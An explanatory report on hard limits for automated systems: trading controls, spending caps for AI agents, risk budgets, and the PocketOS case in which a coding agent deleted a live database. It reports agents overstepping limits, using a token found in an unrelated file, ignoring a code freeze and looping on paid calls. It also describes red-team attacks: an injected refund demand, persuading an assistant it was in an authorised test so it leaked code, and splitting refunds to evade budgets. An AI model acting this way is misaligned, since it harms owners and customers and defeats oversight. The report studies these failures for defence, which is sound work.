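Smaller failures have continued under the American rule. FX News Group's *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders* reports that the US brokerage industry's regulator penalised a firm whose algorithms sent 635 erroneous orders in one day in October 2019. In a more recent case, FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that TD Securities paid $85,000 and that, until July 2025, it had no proper system for recording and reviewing its traders' decisions to override soft blocks. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* seems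 to describe the same case and adds that a price check did not cover orders that customers had changed electronically.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists similar problems across the industry, such as thresholds set too high for a firm's business and separate control systems whose results nobody adds up.

Alerts have also failed as a safeguard since Knight. Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* describes a firm, Velocity, whose new surveillance system produced about 15.2 million alerts for possible market manipulation. Staff closed nearly all of them without investigating. These alerts concerned misconduct rather than runaway orders, but the problem resembles Knight's unread emails on a much larger scale.

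### When stopping causes a loss

A common objection to automatic stops in trading is that they can leave a firm with a risk it was trying to remove. Traders often buy or sell one thing to *hedge* another, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. If a limit allows the first trade but blocks the second, the firm is exposed to any change in price until it can complete the hedge.

A client's trade had exposed Citigroup to a fall in share prices, and the trader meant to hedge part of this exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. A hard block on the whole basket would have delayed the sale until the trader re-entered it correctly. European shares would have had to fall by 83% during the delay for it to cost $48 million, the amount Citigroup lost without the block. The argument for blocking would be weaker with a larger hedge. The client's trade exposed Citigroup to about $1.1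 billion of shares, and if a block had left all of that unhedged, a fall of about 4.5% would have cost as much as the mistake did.

A stop that blocks every order could also have trapped Knight in its unwanted positions. Firms can avoid this by still allowing orders that reduce the gross position once it reaches the limit. But the check then depends on an accurate record of the firm's positions, and Knight's monitoring tool gave inaccurate reports that morning. The SEC suggested that brokers add an early warning as they approach a threshold, to give traders time to complete or reduce their positions before the block takes effect. If nobody responds to the warning, the hard limit still applies, which was not the case with Knight's emails.

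Firms can also raise a limit temporarily when they need to hedge, but they may forget to lower it again. Citigroup had a check that suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 5%, and raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the mistaken order in 2022. The FCA found that the original setting would have reduced the amount sold. FINRA recommends that firms require approval for temporary increases and test any automatic controls meant to reverse them.

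## Spending caps for AI agents

An AI agent spends its owner's money on computing, which an AI company or cloud provider bills by use, and it may also buy things such as groceries or flights. The company that sells the computing sets the price, measures the use and can refuse the next request, so it can enforce a cap by itself. A purchase also involves a shop and a payment service, and usually neither knows what the owner asked the agent to do.

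### A $50,000 bill in under an hour

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security-investigation business, describes a runaway computing bill that involved no attacker. A global financial-services company was using an AI agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. According to the summary in Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), the agent came across a corrupted value in a record, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, at a cost of about $50,000.

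Each call cost only about $3.30, so a limit on the price of a single call would probably not have helped. But the total grew by more than $800 a minute. A global financial company can survive a $50,000 bill, but a self-employed developer might not. Besides running up the bill, the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live business transactions.

Churchill argues that the company needed a ceiling that halts the agent before the next paid call, because an alert about a bill that grows this fast may arrive after the money is spent. The agent should also have stopped and asked for help when its tool failed, but the ceiling would have worked even without that better judgment.

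### Settings that block and settings that notify

Providers offer both spend alerts and hard limits, and customers can easily confuse them. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that an alert sends a notification while requests continue, whereas a hard limit makes requests fail. A monthly limit is hard only if the customer also switches on "Enforce a hard limit". OpenAI's project budgets once only sent notifications. A post on its developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes older instructions that describe them as "soft spending thresholds".

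Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describe similar blocks. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* explains that a company can also send its developers' requests through a gateway, a program that checks each request on the way. The table compares the main settings.

| Setting | What happens at the set amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | OpenAI sends a notification and requests continue |
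| OpenAI hard spend limit | Requests fail until the next month or until somebody raises or removes the limit |
| Anthropic spend limit | Requests fail until a stated date or until somebody raises or removes the limit |
| Anthropic gateway limit | The developer's next request fails, until the day, week or month ends or an administrator raises the cap |
| Google Cloud alerts-only budget | Google sends a notification and usage continues |
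| Google Cloud spend cap | New requests to one service in one project fail, while requests in progress finish |
| Auto-reload | The account buys more credit |

A spending cap's scope matters, as does whether it blocks further spending. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, customers can set a hard limit for a whole organisation, one project or a single API key (the code a program uses to identify its account). Giving each agent its own key and cap keeps a runaway agent from using up the other agents' budget.

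Google Cloud's caps are newer and narrower. Nambi (2026) announced them on 28 July in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible. An agent that can use all four can therefore spend the sum of four caps. Virtual machine rental is not eligible, so an agent with permission to rent machines could run up a large bill without reaching any cap.

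Prepaid credit seems safer if it isn't reloaded automatically, because it then limits total spending, like the prepaid card in the grocery example. When the credit runs out, OpenAI refuses further requests. Anthropic lets customers turn on auto-reload, which buys more credit whenever the balance falls below a chosen threshold. If an account reloads $100 at a time, an agent that spends $800 a minute triggers eight purchases a minute until something else stops it. On Anthropic's Team plans, auto-reload and the monthly spend limit are separate settings, so an owner who uses auto-reload also needs a spend limit.

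A monthly cap also resets on a fixed date. An agent with a $500 cap can spend $500 on the last day of January and another $500 on the first day of February. Nambi wrote that a Google block stays in place until somebody lifts it, but according to Google Cloud's more detailed instructions, it ends automatically when the next month begins. An agent stuck in a loop could then start spending again, even if nobody has fixed the fault.

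If a customer lifts a Google cap by hand without raising the amount, the cap stays off for the rest of the month. Someone who lifts a $500 cap on the third to finish an urgent job may therefore leave the agent without a cap for four weeks. Moving the project to a different billing account deletes the cap.

An agent may also be able to remove the cap. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents a command that deletes an organisation's hard limit. Anyone with a suitable administrator's key can send this command, including an agent.

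### How far spending can pass a cap

OpenAI and Google Cloud both warn that their caps do not take effect instantly. Suppose the cap is *C* dollars and *n* workers (copies of the agent running at once) each spend at most *r* dollars a minute. A charge takes *d* minutes to appear in the total that the provider checks. When true spending reaches *C*, the provider still sees the total from *d* minutes earlier, so it starts blocking requests *d* minutes too late. The workers can spend at most *n* × *r* × *d* in that time, which gives

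total spending ≤ *C* + *n* × *r* × *d*.

With a $500 cap, a 60-minute delay and 20 workers each spending $2 a minute, the total can reach $500 + 20 × $2 × 60 = $2,900, nearly six times the cap. Requests still in progress when the block begins can add a little more.

An hour is a realistic delay for ordinary billing data, which Nambi says can take hours to reconcile. Google's caps on AI services use faster estimates and trigger within minutes. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports a delay of about ten minutes for the Gemini API, which gives programs access to Google's AI models, and notes that customers pay for any spending over the cap. A ten-minute delay would reduce the total in the example to $900.

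The accounting agent spent money much faster, at $830 a minute. A $500 cap with a ten-minute delay would have let it spend about $8,800. That would have cut the bill by more than 80%, but the company would still have paid almost 18 times the cap.

Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they are willing to spend. This works only if the overshoot is small. In the first example the overshoot can reach $2,400, so even a cap of zero would not keep spending within $500. The owner would have to run fewer workers, slow them down or find a meter that reports spending sooner. Four workers could spend $480 during the delay, so the cap could be at most $20.

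The formula also requires some limit on *n* and *r*, so a spending cap with a slow meter depends on a rate limit, as the loss at Knight did. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* treats rate limits and spending limits separately, and a customer who wants to bound the overshoot needs both.

Anthropic's gateway checks every request, which shortens the delay. If the gateway adds each charge to the total as soon as a request finishes, only the requests already in progress can push spending past the cap. With 20 requests in progress at up to $3.30 each, the overshoot is at most $66.

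Reserving money before each action removes the overshoot completely. A ledger keeps track of the money already spent, *S*, and the money reserved for actions in progress, *R*. Before an action that could cost at most *p*, the ledger checks whether

*S* + *R* + *p* ≤ *C*.

If so, it adds *p* to *R* and lets the action start; otherwise it refuses. When the action ends, the ledger removes *p* from *R* and adds the actual cost to *S*. The actual cost is at most *p*, so this step cannot increase *S* + *R*. Since *S* + *R* starts at zero and no reservation can take it above *C*, spending never exceeds the cap, however many workers are running and however late the bill arrives.

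The proof holds only if every action has a maximum price, and the price of an AI request depends partly on how long the answer is. The customer can limit that part of the price by capping the answer's length. Every paid action must also go through the ledger, which must check the remaining budget and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, two workers could both see that $10 is left and spend $8 each.

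If a ledger had reserved $3.30 for each of the accounting agent's calls, a $500 cap would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, in well under a minute. But reservations tie up money. If 20 workers each reserve $10 for calls that usually cost $1, the ledger has to start turning some away once total spending passes $300. The remaining workers can still use most of the last $200, but the work slows down.

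### Limits on what an agent buys

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of an owner who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the agent presents a valid access code, which the owner may have approved weeks earlier. The shop can't see the instruction not to buy, which stays with the company that runs the agent. A spending cap of $30 would not have prevented the purchase.

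Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to attach such limits to the purchase by putting them into digitally signed records called *mandates*. If the owner won't be present for the purchase, the mandate can state a maximum price, a time limit and other conditions. The signature shows who approved the limits and whether anyone has changed them since. Luitel notes that these records can help settle a dispute, but that AP2 does not determine who bears the loss.

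A signed limit becomes a hard limit only if some company checks it before the money moves. Luitel proposes that the shop do this at checkout. That works for a limit on the price of one item or for a ban on buying, but a shop cannot see what the agent has spent elsewhere. If ten shops each accept the same $30 mandate, the agent can spend $300. To prevent this, either each mandate must work only once, or a company that sees all the payments, such as the owner's bank, must keep a running total.

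Card networks can restrict payments with *tokens*, which are substitute card numbers. A network can make a token work only at a particular merchant or from a particular device, so a thief who steals a token restricted to one grocer can't use it at another shop. The bank can also decline any payment over the card's limit.

Cryptocurrency wallets use *allowances*. Under the common ERC-20 standard, an owner can let a program transfer up to, say, 300 digital dollars. The code that runs the currency subtracts each transfer from the allowance and rejects any transfer larger than what is left. It does this in the same step that moves the money, so the agent can't exceed the allowance. However, allowances under the basic standard don't expire or restrict who receives the money, and no bank can reverse a transfer to a thief.

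In all of these systems, a bad purchase within the limits normally goes through and the owner is charged. Getting the money back depends on the shop's return policy, the payment company's rules and the law. Under US rules for debit cards, a payment generally does not count as unauthorised if the owner gave the card to the person who made it, unless the owner had told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It is unclear how this rule applies to a software agent.

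The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for a user to record their actions in real time. According to Luitel, it would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the records of the shop and the payment service. Until the rules are clearer, owners should probably set a spending cap they can afford to lose in full.

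### Charging for risk instead of price

The price of an action can be a poor guide to the damage it might do. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes giving an agent a risk budget and charging it for the loss that each action might cause. An action goes through three steps:

1. *Quote.* The system translates the agent's proposal into a standard form and estimates a cautious upper figure for the loss it could cause, compared with a safe alternative. For deleting a table, the safe alternative is to write the proposal in a log. For a large refund, it is to prepare a draft for a person to approve.
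2. *Bind.* If this figure, the *reserve*, fits within the remaining budget, the system subtracts it and issues a token for that one action. If not, the system takes the safe alternative or asks a person.
3. *Commit.* A separate program holds the real passwords and carries out the action only if the token is valid. The token states a maximum charge. If the data has changed since the quote, the token stops working and the system has to make a new quote.

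The agent never holds a password for the database or the payment service, so a confused or hijacked agent can propose a harmful action but cannot carry it out alone. The ledger checks the budget and reserves part of it in one step, so two agents sharing a budget can't both spend the same part. Unlike a spending ledger, this ledger keeps the whole reserve even if the action causes no loss.

Chen proves that total losses stay within the total reserves with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. The proof adds up the chances that each reserve is too small. For example, if *α* is 5% and the agent takes 100 actions, each reserve must be large enough with a probability of 99.95%. This guarantee is weaker than the bound on spending because it depends on how accurate the loss estimates are. In the other 5% of cases, the budget does not limit the loss at all.

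Chen tested the system with three AI models on a real database. In one task, a table looked unused but was needed, and deleting it counted as a loss of $1,350. In the other, wrongly deleting old rows cost $700. With a budget of 500 units, the system prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs. But the harmful actions needed reserves of roughly 5,700 to 6,400 units, so a budget of 500 could never have allowed them. The result shows that the system can refuse an action, but gives little evidence about whether its loss estimates would be right for a new kind of action.

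A budget of 6,500 allowed the system to approve deleting the table. The two OpenAI models deleted it in all five of their runs. DeepSeek's model deleted it in two and did not propose deleting it in the other three, so the outcome again depended on the model's judgment.

The change was just as abrupt when Chen replayed 360 recorded sets of proposals under different budgets. The average loss rose from zero with a budget of 5,250 to $227 with 6,250 and $947 with 6,500. A budget protects the owner from the worst action only if the budget is smaller than that action's reserve.

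A simulation of five customer-service cases, including refunds, a coupon and an account deletion, shows a more gradual trade-off. The losses include those from refusing legitimate requests. "Authority released" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that the system allowed, weighted by type and size.

| Risk budget | Authority released (%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | $13 |
| 200 | 40 | $42 |
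| 400 | 63 | $52 |
| 700 | 77 | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100 | $302 |

A fixed limit on each action released 75% of the authority with an average loss of $287. The risk budget of 700 released slightly more with about half the loss. These results suggest that a limit on the total can be less restrictive than a per-action limit that gives similar protection, but they come from five invented cases, which are too few to show that the advantage would hold in a real business.

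Chen also found two ways around the budget. The first was to split a refund. A $500 refund needs a reserve of 675 units, so a budget of 500 units blocks it. But the system treated coupons of up to $50 as harmless and did not count them against the budget, so an agent could give away the same $500 as ten $50 coupons. This is the same trick as the $9,999 orders in Reid and colleagues' purchasing example.

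Chen's solution is to add up the payments to each customer and require a reserve of 1.5 units for every dollar above the first $50. Ten $50 coupons then need the same reserve as the $500 refund, 1.5 × ($500 − $50) = 675 units. If the system added the coupons one at a time, it would still allow seven, because $350 needs a reserve of only 450 units. It therefore calculates the reserve for the whole bundle before issuing the first coupon. An agent might still manage to issue seven coupons, one a day, if the system didn't recognise them as a bundle, but their total reserve would stay within the budget.

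The second way was to hide a deletion inside a general-purpose command. The system treated the command as an ordinary message to an outside service, reserved 230 units instead of 1,000, and let it run. The revised version reads the contents of such commands before it sets the reserve. This fixed the problem in Chen's test, but other tools may have commands that the system can't recognise.

### What the limits cost

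OpenAI warns that a hard limit can interrupt "production traffic", the requests that a company's live services depend on. If a busy shop reaches its monthly cap on the 20th, its customer-service agent stops working for the rest of the month unless somebody raises the cap. On Google Cloud, a service can take up to an hour to recover fully after somebody lifts a cap. Companies can keep a runaway experiment from shutting down live services by putting the two in separate projects.

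Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also waste the money it has already spent. An agent booking a trip might pay for a flight and then run out of computing budget before it books the hotel. The owner could avoid this by reserving enough budget for the whole task before the agent starts, but a cautious reservation would leave less for other tasks.

Chen's method has a similar drawback, because its reserves can be much larger than the losses they cover. Deleting the important table required a reserve of about 6,400 units to cover a loss of $1,350. In a replay of recorded airline-service conversations, a budget of 500 allowed only 12 of the 48 actions that carried a charge. Chen did not measure how the refusals would have affected customers, since a replay can't show what they would have done next.

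Asking a person to approve each blocked action may not solve the problem either. In the live test, the table task produced 1.8 to 3.0 requests for human review per run, depending on the model. At that rate, 1,000 blocked runs a day would produce 1,800 to 3,000 requests. Staff who receive that many may start approving them without reading, much as Citigroup's trader overrode hundreds of warnings with one click. The models often proposed further actions after a refusal, so some requests would probably be repeats, and grouping them would help.

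### Cheap actions that do serious harm

A spending cap limits the total price of an agent's actions, but that price may have little to do with the harm they cause. A command that erases a database can cost almost nothing to run. The accounting agent could have made about 150 calls within a $500 cap. With write access to the billing databases, it might have disrupted customers' transactions even with that many calls.

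Google built a customer-service agent to demonstrate an attack. A customer with a $149 order tells the agent to issue a $10,000 refund and to run code that reveals the server's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* explains that an attacker may be able to talk the model out of an instruction never to refund more than the order's value. A check outside the model could limit the refund to $149, but it would not protect the passwords, because revealing them costs almost nothing. A thief who has them may be able to bypass the agent and its limits.

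Mandiant's testers got a company's AI assistant to disclose secrets in a similar way, according to *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). They convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it access to an account they controlled on GitHub, a website for storing code. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive internal code to the testers' account. Copying the code would have used very little of any spending budget, and after a real attack the company could not have made the code secret again.

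Chen's risk budget covers more than money, but it doesn't cover reading data, which the system counts against a separate budget. Chen leaves the question of how to value lost privacy to future work. Sending data to an outsider does use up some of the risk budget, but someone has to estimate in advance what the data is worth. If a company rates a file of customer records as an ordinary attachment, an agent can leak it and use no more of the budget than it would for a routine email.

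## A coding agent that deleted a company's data

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. The deletion took one command and about nine seconds. The command cost next to nothing, so a spending cap would not have stopped it. A rate limit wouldn't have helped either, because the agent needed only one request. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, allows customers on its Pro plan 10,000 requests an hour, according to Railway's *Public API*.

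### What happened

PocketOS's founder published his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in *staging*, a copy of the system for testing, when a login detail did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database. To do that it needed a *token*, a code Railway uses to identify which customer sent a request. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent the delete command. The volume held the *production* database, the live one that customers use.

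When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. The guess is a plausible cause, but a model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what led to it.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

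News reports disagree about whose products were involved. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* correctly reports that Anysphere makes Cursor. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, writes that Anthropic operates it, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls it Railway's code editor. Crane and Railway both published the command, which went to Railway's own address with a Railway token and also removed the backups from view. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrongly says the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud and then tracked down the backups separately.

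Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have set up no backups themselves. The deletion had also made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, and Abdelwahab does not make clear which copy Railway restored. Crane and Railway's chief executive both told Leib that the work took 30 minutes once the chief executive had contacted Crane, so PocketOS spent most of the outage waiting for an answer.

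PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked for any surviving copy (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread doesn't mention a recovery. Recovery may be even less likely with other hosts. O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* points out that the big cloud companies don't keep copies to protect customers from their own mistakes.

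### Four powers that combined

The agent chose badly, but it could only cause this much loss because it had access to a token, the token had far too much power, the deletion took effect immediately, and the backups were deleted along with the volume. Changing any one of these conditions would have prevented or reduced the loss, even if the agent had made the same choices.

An agent's authority includes everything it can reach, whether or not anyone meant to grant it. Information Age reports that when critics told Crane he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." If the token had expired or been stored where the agent couldn't read it, the search would have found nothing usable, and the agent would probably have had to ask a person. Cursor's protections may not prevent such a search. According to a reply in *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's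 forum, its protection for outside files covers the agent's editing tools but not terminal commands. On Windows, those commands can reach anything on the disk that the user can.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could do anything in his Railway account. He complains that Railway's tokens could not be narrowed. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. Customers can limit a token to one workspace or to a single environment, such as staging, but not to particular kinds of operation. A token for staging could not have affected the production volume. But if Crane needed to change the live service's domains, even the narrowest token that allowed this could have deleted the live database. In that case, only a token limited to domains would have blocked the command.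 A user's report confirms that single-environment tokens can delete volumes (0xsikipon, in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*).

Giving an agent a token with narrow permissions does little good if it can find one with broader permissions. According to O'Reilly, the PocketOS agent had a limited token and went looking for a better one, and the same thing happened to a client of the article's author. Every system that accepts a token must also enforce its limits. Railway's systems failed to do this in October 2026, when an attacker stole a credential that its servers used for building customers' software (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*). Railway had intended the credential only for builds, but an internal scheduling system accepted it as a trusted login, and the attacker used it to read secrets from other builds.

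The deletion was immediate only because the agent used Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands to Railway. Users who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. A week after the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for the API. If that delay had been in place, Crane, who was contacting Railway within ten minutes, could have undone the deletion.

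Crane also wants a confirmation step. O'Reilly objects that APIs exist for automation, so customers who want a person to confirm each deletion have to build that themselves. Requiring the agent to type "DELETE" would not have prevented the deletion, since an agent trying to delete the volume would have typed it. Crane's better suggestion is approval by text message or email, which the agent can't complete by itself unless it can read the messages.

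A delay doesn't require anyone to approve a deletion in advance, but somebody has to notice the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, the 48 hours have passed and the data is gone. The delay also doesn't cover every way of losing data. Two weeks after the incident, a customer who had accidentally replaced a volume learned that the delay applied to deleting a volume but not to wiping it (muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*). Nor does the delay start if an agent empties every table in a database, because the volume is still in place.

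The backups were exposed because they belonged to the volume they were supposed to protect. Railway's *Backups* still lists as a limitation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. A copy in a separate account, under a password the agent could not find, would have survived the same command.

### Reversibility as a limit

A good backup does not stop an agent from deleting anything, but it limits what the deletion costs. Suppose a company makes a backup at least every *b* hours and each hour of lost data costs *v* dollars to recreate. If the service is down for *t* hours, at *c* dollars an hour, then

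loss ≤ *v* × *b* + *c* × *t*.

An imaginary booking company loses $200 for each hour of data lost and $300 for each hour of downtime. With daily backups and a four-hour restore, the most it can lose is $200 × 24 + $300 × 4 = $6,000. The table shows how this maximum changes with the backup and the downtime.

| Newest usable copy | Hours of downtime | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days old | 4 | $433,200 |
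| 1 day old | 30 | $13,800 |
| 1 day old | 4 | $6,000 |
| 1 minute old | 4 | $1,203 |
| Original, restored within the delay | 1 | $300 |

Once backups are frequent, most of the remaining loss comes from downtime, including the time before anyone notices the problem. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for one common type of database, therefore advises customers to practise restoring and to record how long it took and how old the copy was. Customers who haven't practised can only guess *t*, and they don't know whether the backup works.

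The bound also holds only if the agent cannot reach the backup. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes continuous archiving, which can cut the gap to about a minute. But the archive sits in Railway storage, and its password permits writing as well as reading. According to the backup guide, only offsite copies survive the deletion of a volume or a whole project. Yet the guide's example puts those copies in a storage bucket inside the same project, where an account-wide token like Crane's might delete them too. The guide also mentions storage outside Railway, which is safer.

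Damage that goes unnoticed is harder to reverse than deletion. Railway keeps daily backups for six days. If an agent starts changing prices in a database and nobody notices for a week, a company with only daily backups has no clean backup left, and its newest usable copy of the data may be months old.

The figures for *v* and *c* also depend on who bears the harm. PocketOS could restore its database, but the rental firms had already started work on a Saturday without their bookings. Restoring a database also doesn't undo emails or payments an agent has sent.

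### Why backups do not help with disclosed data

Backups can restore deleted data, but they can't undo a disclosure, because other people then have copies that the company can't take back. If the agent had posted the rental firms' customer lists on a public website, backups would not have reduced the harm.

Passwords and tokens are a partial exception, because their owner can disable a stolen one. In the October attack, the intruder obtained and decrypted secrets from up to about 100,000 of Railway's customer workspaces. Railway cancelled every user session and token, but not until almost 37 hours after the first break-in. Cooper and colleagues believe the attacker wanted keys to AI services, to resell them. A spending cap on such a key limits the charges a thief can run up before the owner replaces it. A customer's home address can't be replaced, so data like that has to be protected beforehand,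 by restricting what the agent can read and where it can send it.

### Written rules and enforced permissions

PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules, and Cursor had added its own. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command, so the agent arguably violated the rule's purpose but not its wording. Written rules often fail to cover cases like this, and the agent then has to rely on its own judgment.

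A clearer instruction might not have been enough. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted a live database even though it had acknowledged an unambiguous freeze on changes. In both cases the agent had a working credential, and nothing checked its command against the rule. A read-only database password would have blocked the Replit deletion, however the agent interpreted the freeze.

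Railway's chief executive first told Crane that this should not be possible and that "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how an AI system behaves. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own assistant, but they could not have restrained another company's agent, which called the API directly. He also argues that an agent can't go rogue if it connects through Railway's newer interface for AI tools, because that interface offers only a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, because an agent could still do whatever harm those tools allow.

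### Would a better model have avoided it?

The case for improving the model is serious. The agent guessed when it could have checked, and it used a token that nobody had given it for the job. A more careful model would have stopped and asked, without losing any useful access. Better judgment also helps where permissions can't, such as when an agent must edit live records to do its job and could edit them wrongly.

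Crane replies that he had already followed this advice by paying for what he considered the best model on sale. Such accidents have continued with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production system for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In September, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*.

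These anecdotes don't show how often newer models make such mistakes. The rate per task may well have fallen a lot. But if a model errs a tenth as often and companies give it twenty times as much work, they will see twice as many deletions, and each one can still destroy everything the agent's credentials give it access to. More capable agents may also be better at finding a forgotten token. People make this mistake too. The customer who lost a database on 13 April described deleting the wrong volume while trying to fix a fault. Companies kept backups long before they had AI agents because they expected even good engineers to make mistakes sometimes.

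### What narrower grants would have cost

Independent backups are cheap. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for storage, so a company that saves a compressed 10-gigabyte copy every night and keeps the last 30 would pay $4.50 a month, plus a charge for uploading. Railway's guide includes a short script for this. Setting it up and testing a restore probably takes an afternoon, while Crane expected sorting out the mismatched billing records alone to take weeks.

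Separating systems costs more because it means paying for some things twice. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, lost its production system in 2026 when Claude Code ran a command that wiped it. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says his first mistake was reusing the platform's network for a second project to save money. The accident also raised his costs, according to his own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

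The 48-hour delay matters little for a database that a company deletes only once. It is more of a nuisance for automated tests that create and delete a volume every hour, since up to 48 discarded volumes could be awaiting permanent deletion at any time.

Narrow tokens slow developers down the most. 0xsikipon found that Railway's single-environment tokens can delete a volume but can't rename one, so a script that needs to rename volumes has to use a wider token. This pushes developers back towards the kind of token that PocketOS had. Short-lived tokens also interrupt work. If an agent has to ask for a new one each time it needs access to production, a run left overnight may stop at the first request. O'Reilly notes that confining an agent to part of the disk would have hidden the token but also makes the agent less useful. Developers who run into these delays every day have a strong incentive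 to leave one powerful token where the agent can find it.

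## Permission limits enforced outside the model

PocketOS's agent could delete a live database because it found a token that allowed the deletion. A company can keep its tokens out of the agent's reach and have a separate program check each action before carrying it out. Such a program can apply much finer rules than most tokens do, such as allowing emails to only one person. But somebody has to write those rules, and rules strict enough to stop bad actions often stop useful ones too.

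### From a proposed action to its effect

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as "send email" with a recipient and a message. The call then passes through several programs:

1. The *harness*, the program that runs the agent, reads the tool call from the model's output.
2. The harness forwards the call to a tool server, often using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.
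3. The tool server adds a credential and sends the request to a service, such as an email provider.
4. The email provider checks the credential and sends the message.

Nothing leaves the mailbox until the last step, so the harness, the tool server and the provider can each enforce permission limits before then. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) calls the line between a model's decision and its effect the *execution boundary*, and argues that enforcement is possible only there.

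The provider's check covers every route to the mailbox, but it is usually based only on what the credential allows, not on what the owner asked for. The harness can check calls against the owner's request, but only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can also run terminal commands might get around the harness's check with a token it has found, as PocketOS's agent did.

Lee and Lee compared written instructions with enforcement by a program outside the model, using records with fields that a contract required the data's owner to hide. The fields reached the model in all 105 cases when only an instruction protected them, and in none when the program removed them first. But the program recognised only named fields, and sensitive values elsewhere in the records reached the model in all seven tests.

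### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A *capability* is a token that names a resource and grants particular rights to it, such as "read message 4417" or "send one message to the bookkeeper". An ordinary login instead identifies a person to the service, which then allows everything that person may do.

A program that works for several people can become a *confused deputy*, which means that somebody tricks it into using its own powers on their behalf. Norm Hardy, who named the problem in 1988, described a compiler that had permission to write to the directory where a computer company kept its billing records. A customer gave the billing file's name as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the records, even though the customer had no right to touch that file. The request would have failed if the customer had needed to hand over a capability for the output file instead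 of a name.

An agent that handles email is a deputy too. It has its owner's powers while it reads text from strangers, and the model may mistake part of a stranger's message for an instruction, a problem known as *prompt injection*. Narrow capabilities limit what a deceived agent can do. But an agent with one capability to read the mailbox and another to send messages to anyone could combine them to leak the mailbox's contents.

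### One email task under four grants

Suppose an owner asks an agent to find last month's invoice from an accountant and forward it to a bookkeeper, and one message in the mailbox contains an injected instruction. The table shows how the worst case depends on what the owner lets the agent do.

| Grant | Worst case | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Read, send and delete anything | A stranger receives the whole mailbox, which the agent then deletes | Nothing |
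| Read anything, send only to the bookkeeper | The bookkeeper receives the owner's private messages | Ask the accountant for a missing invoice |
| Read the accountant's messages from last month, write drafts only | The owner sends a bad draft without reading it | Finish without the owner, or find an invoice sent from a new address |
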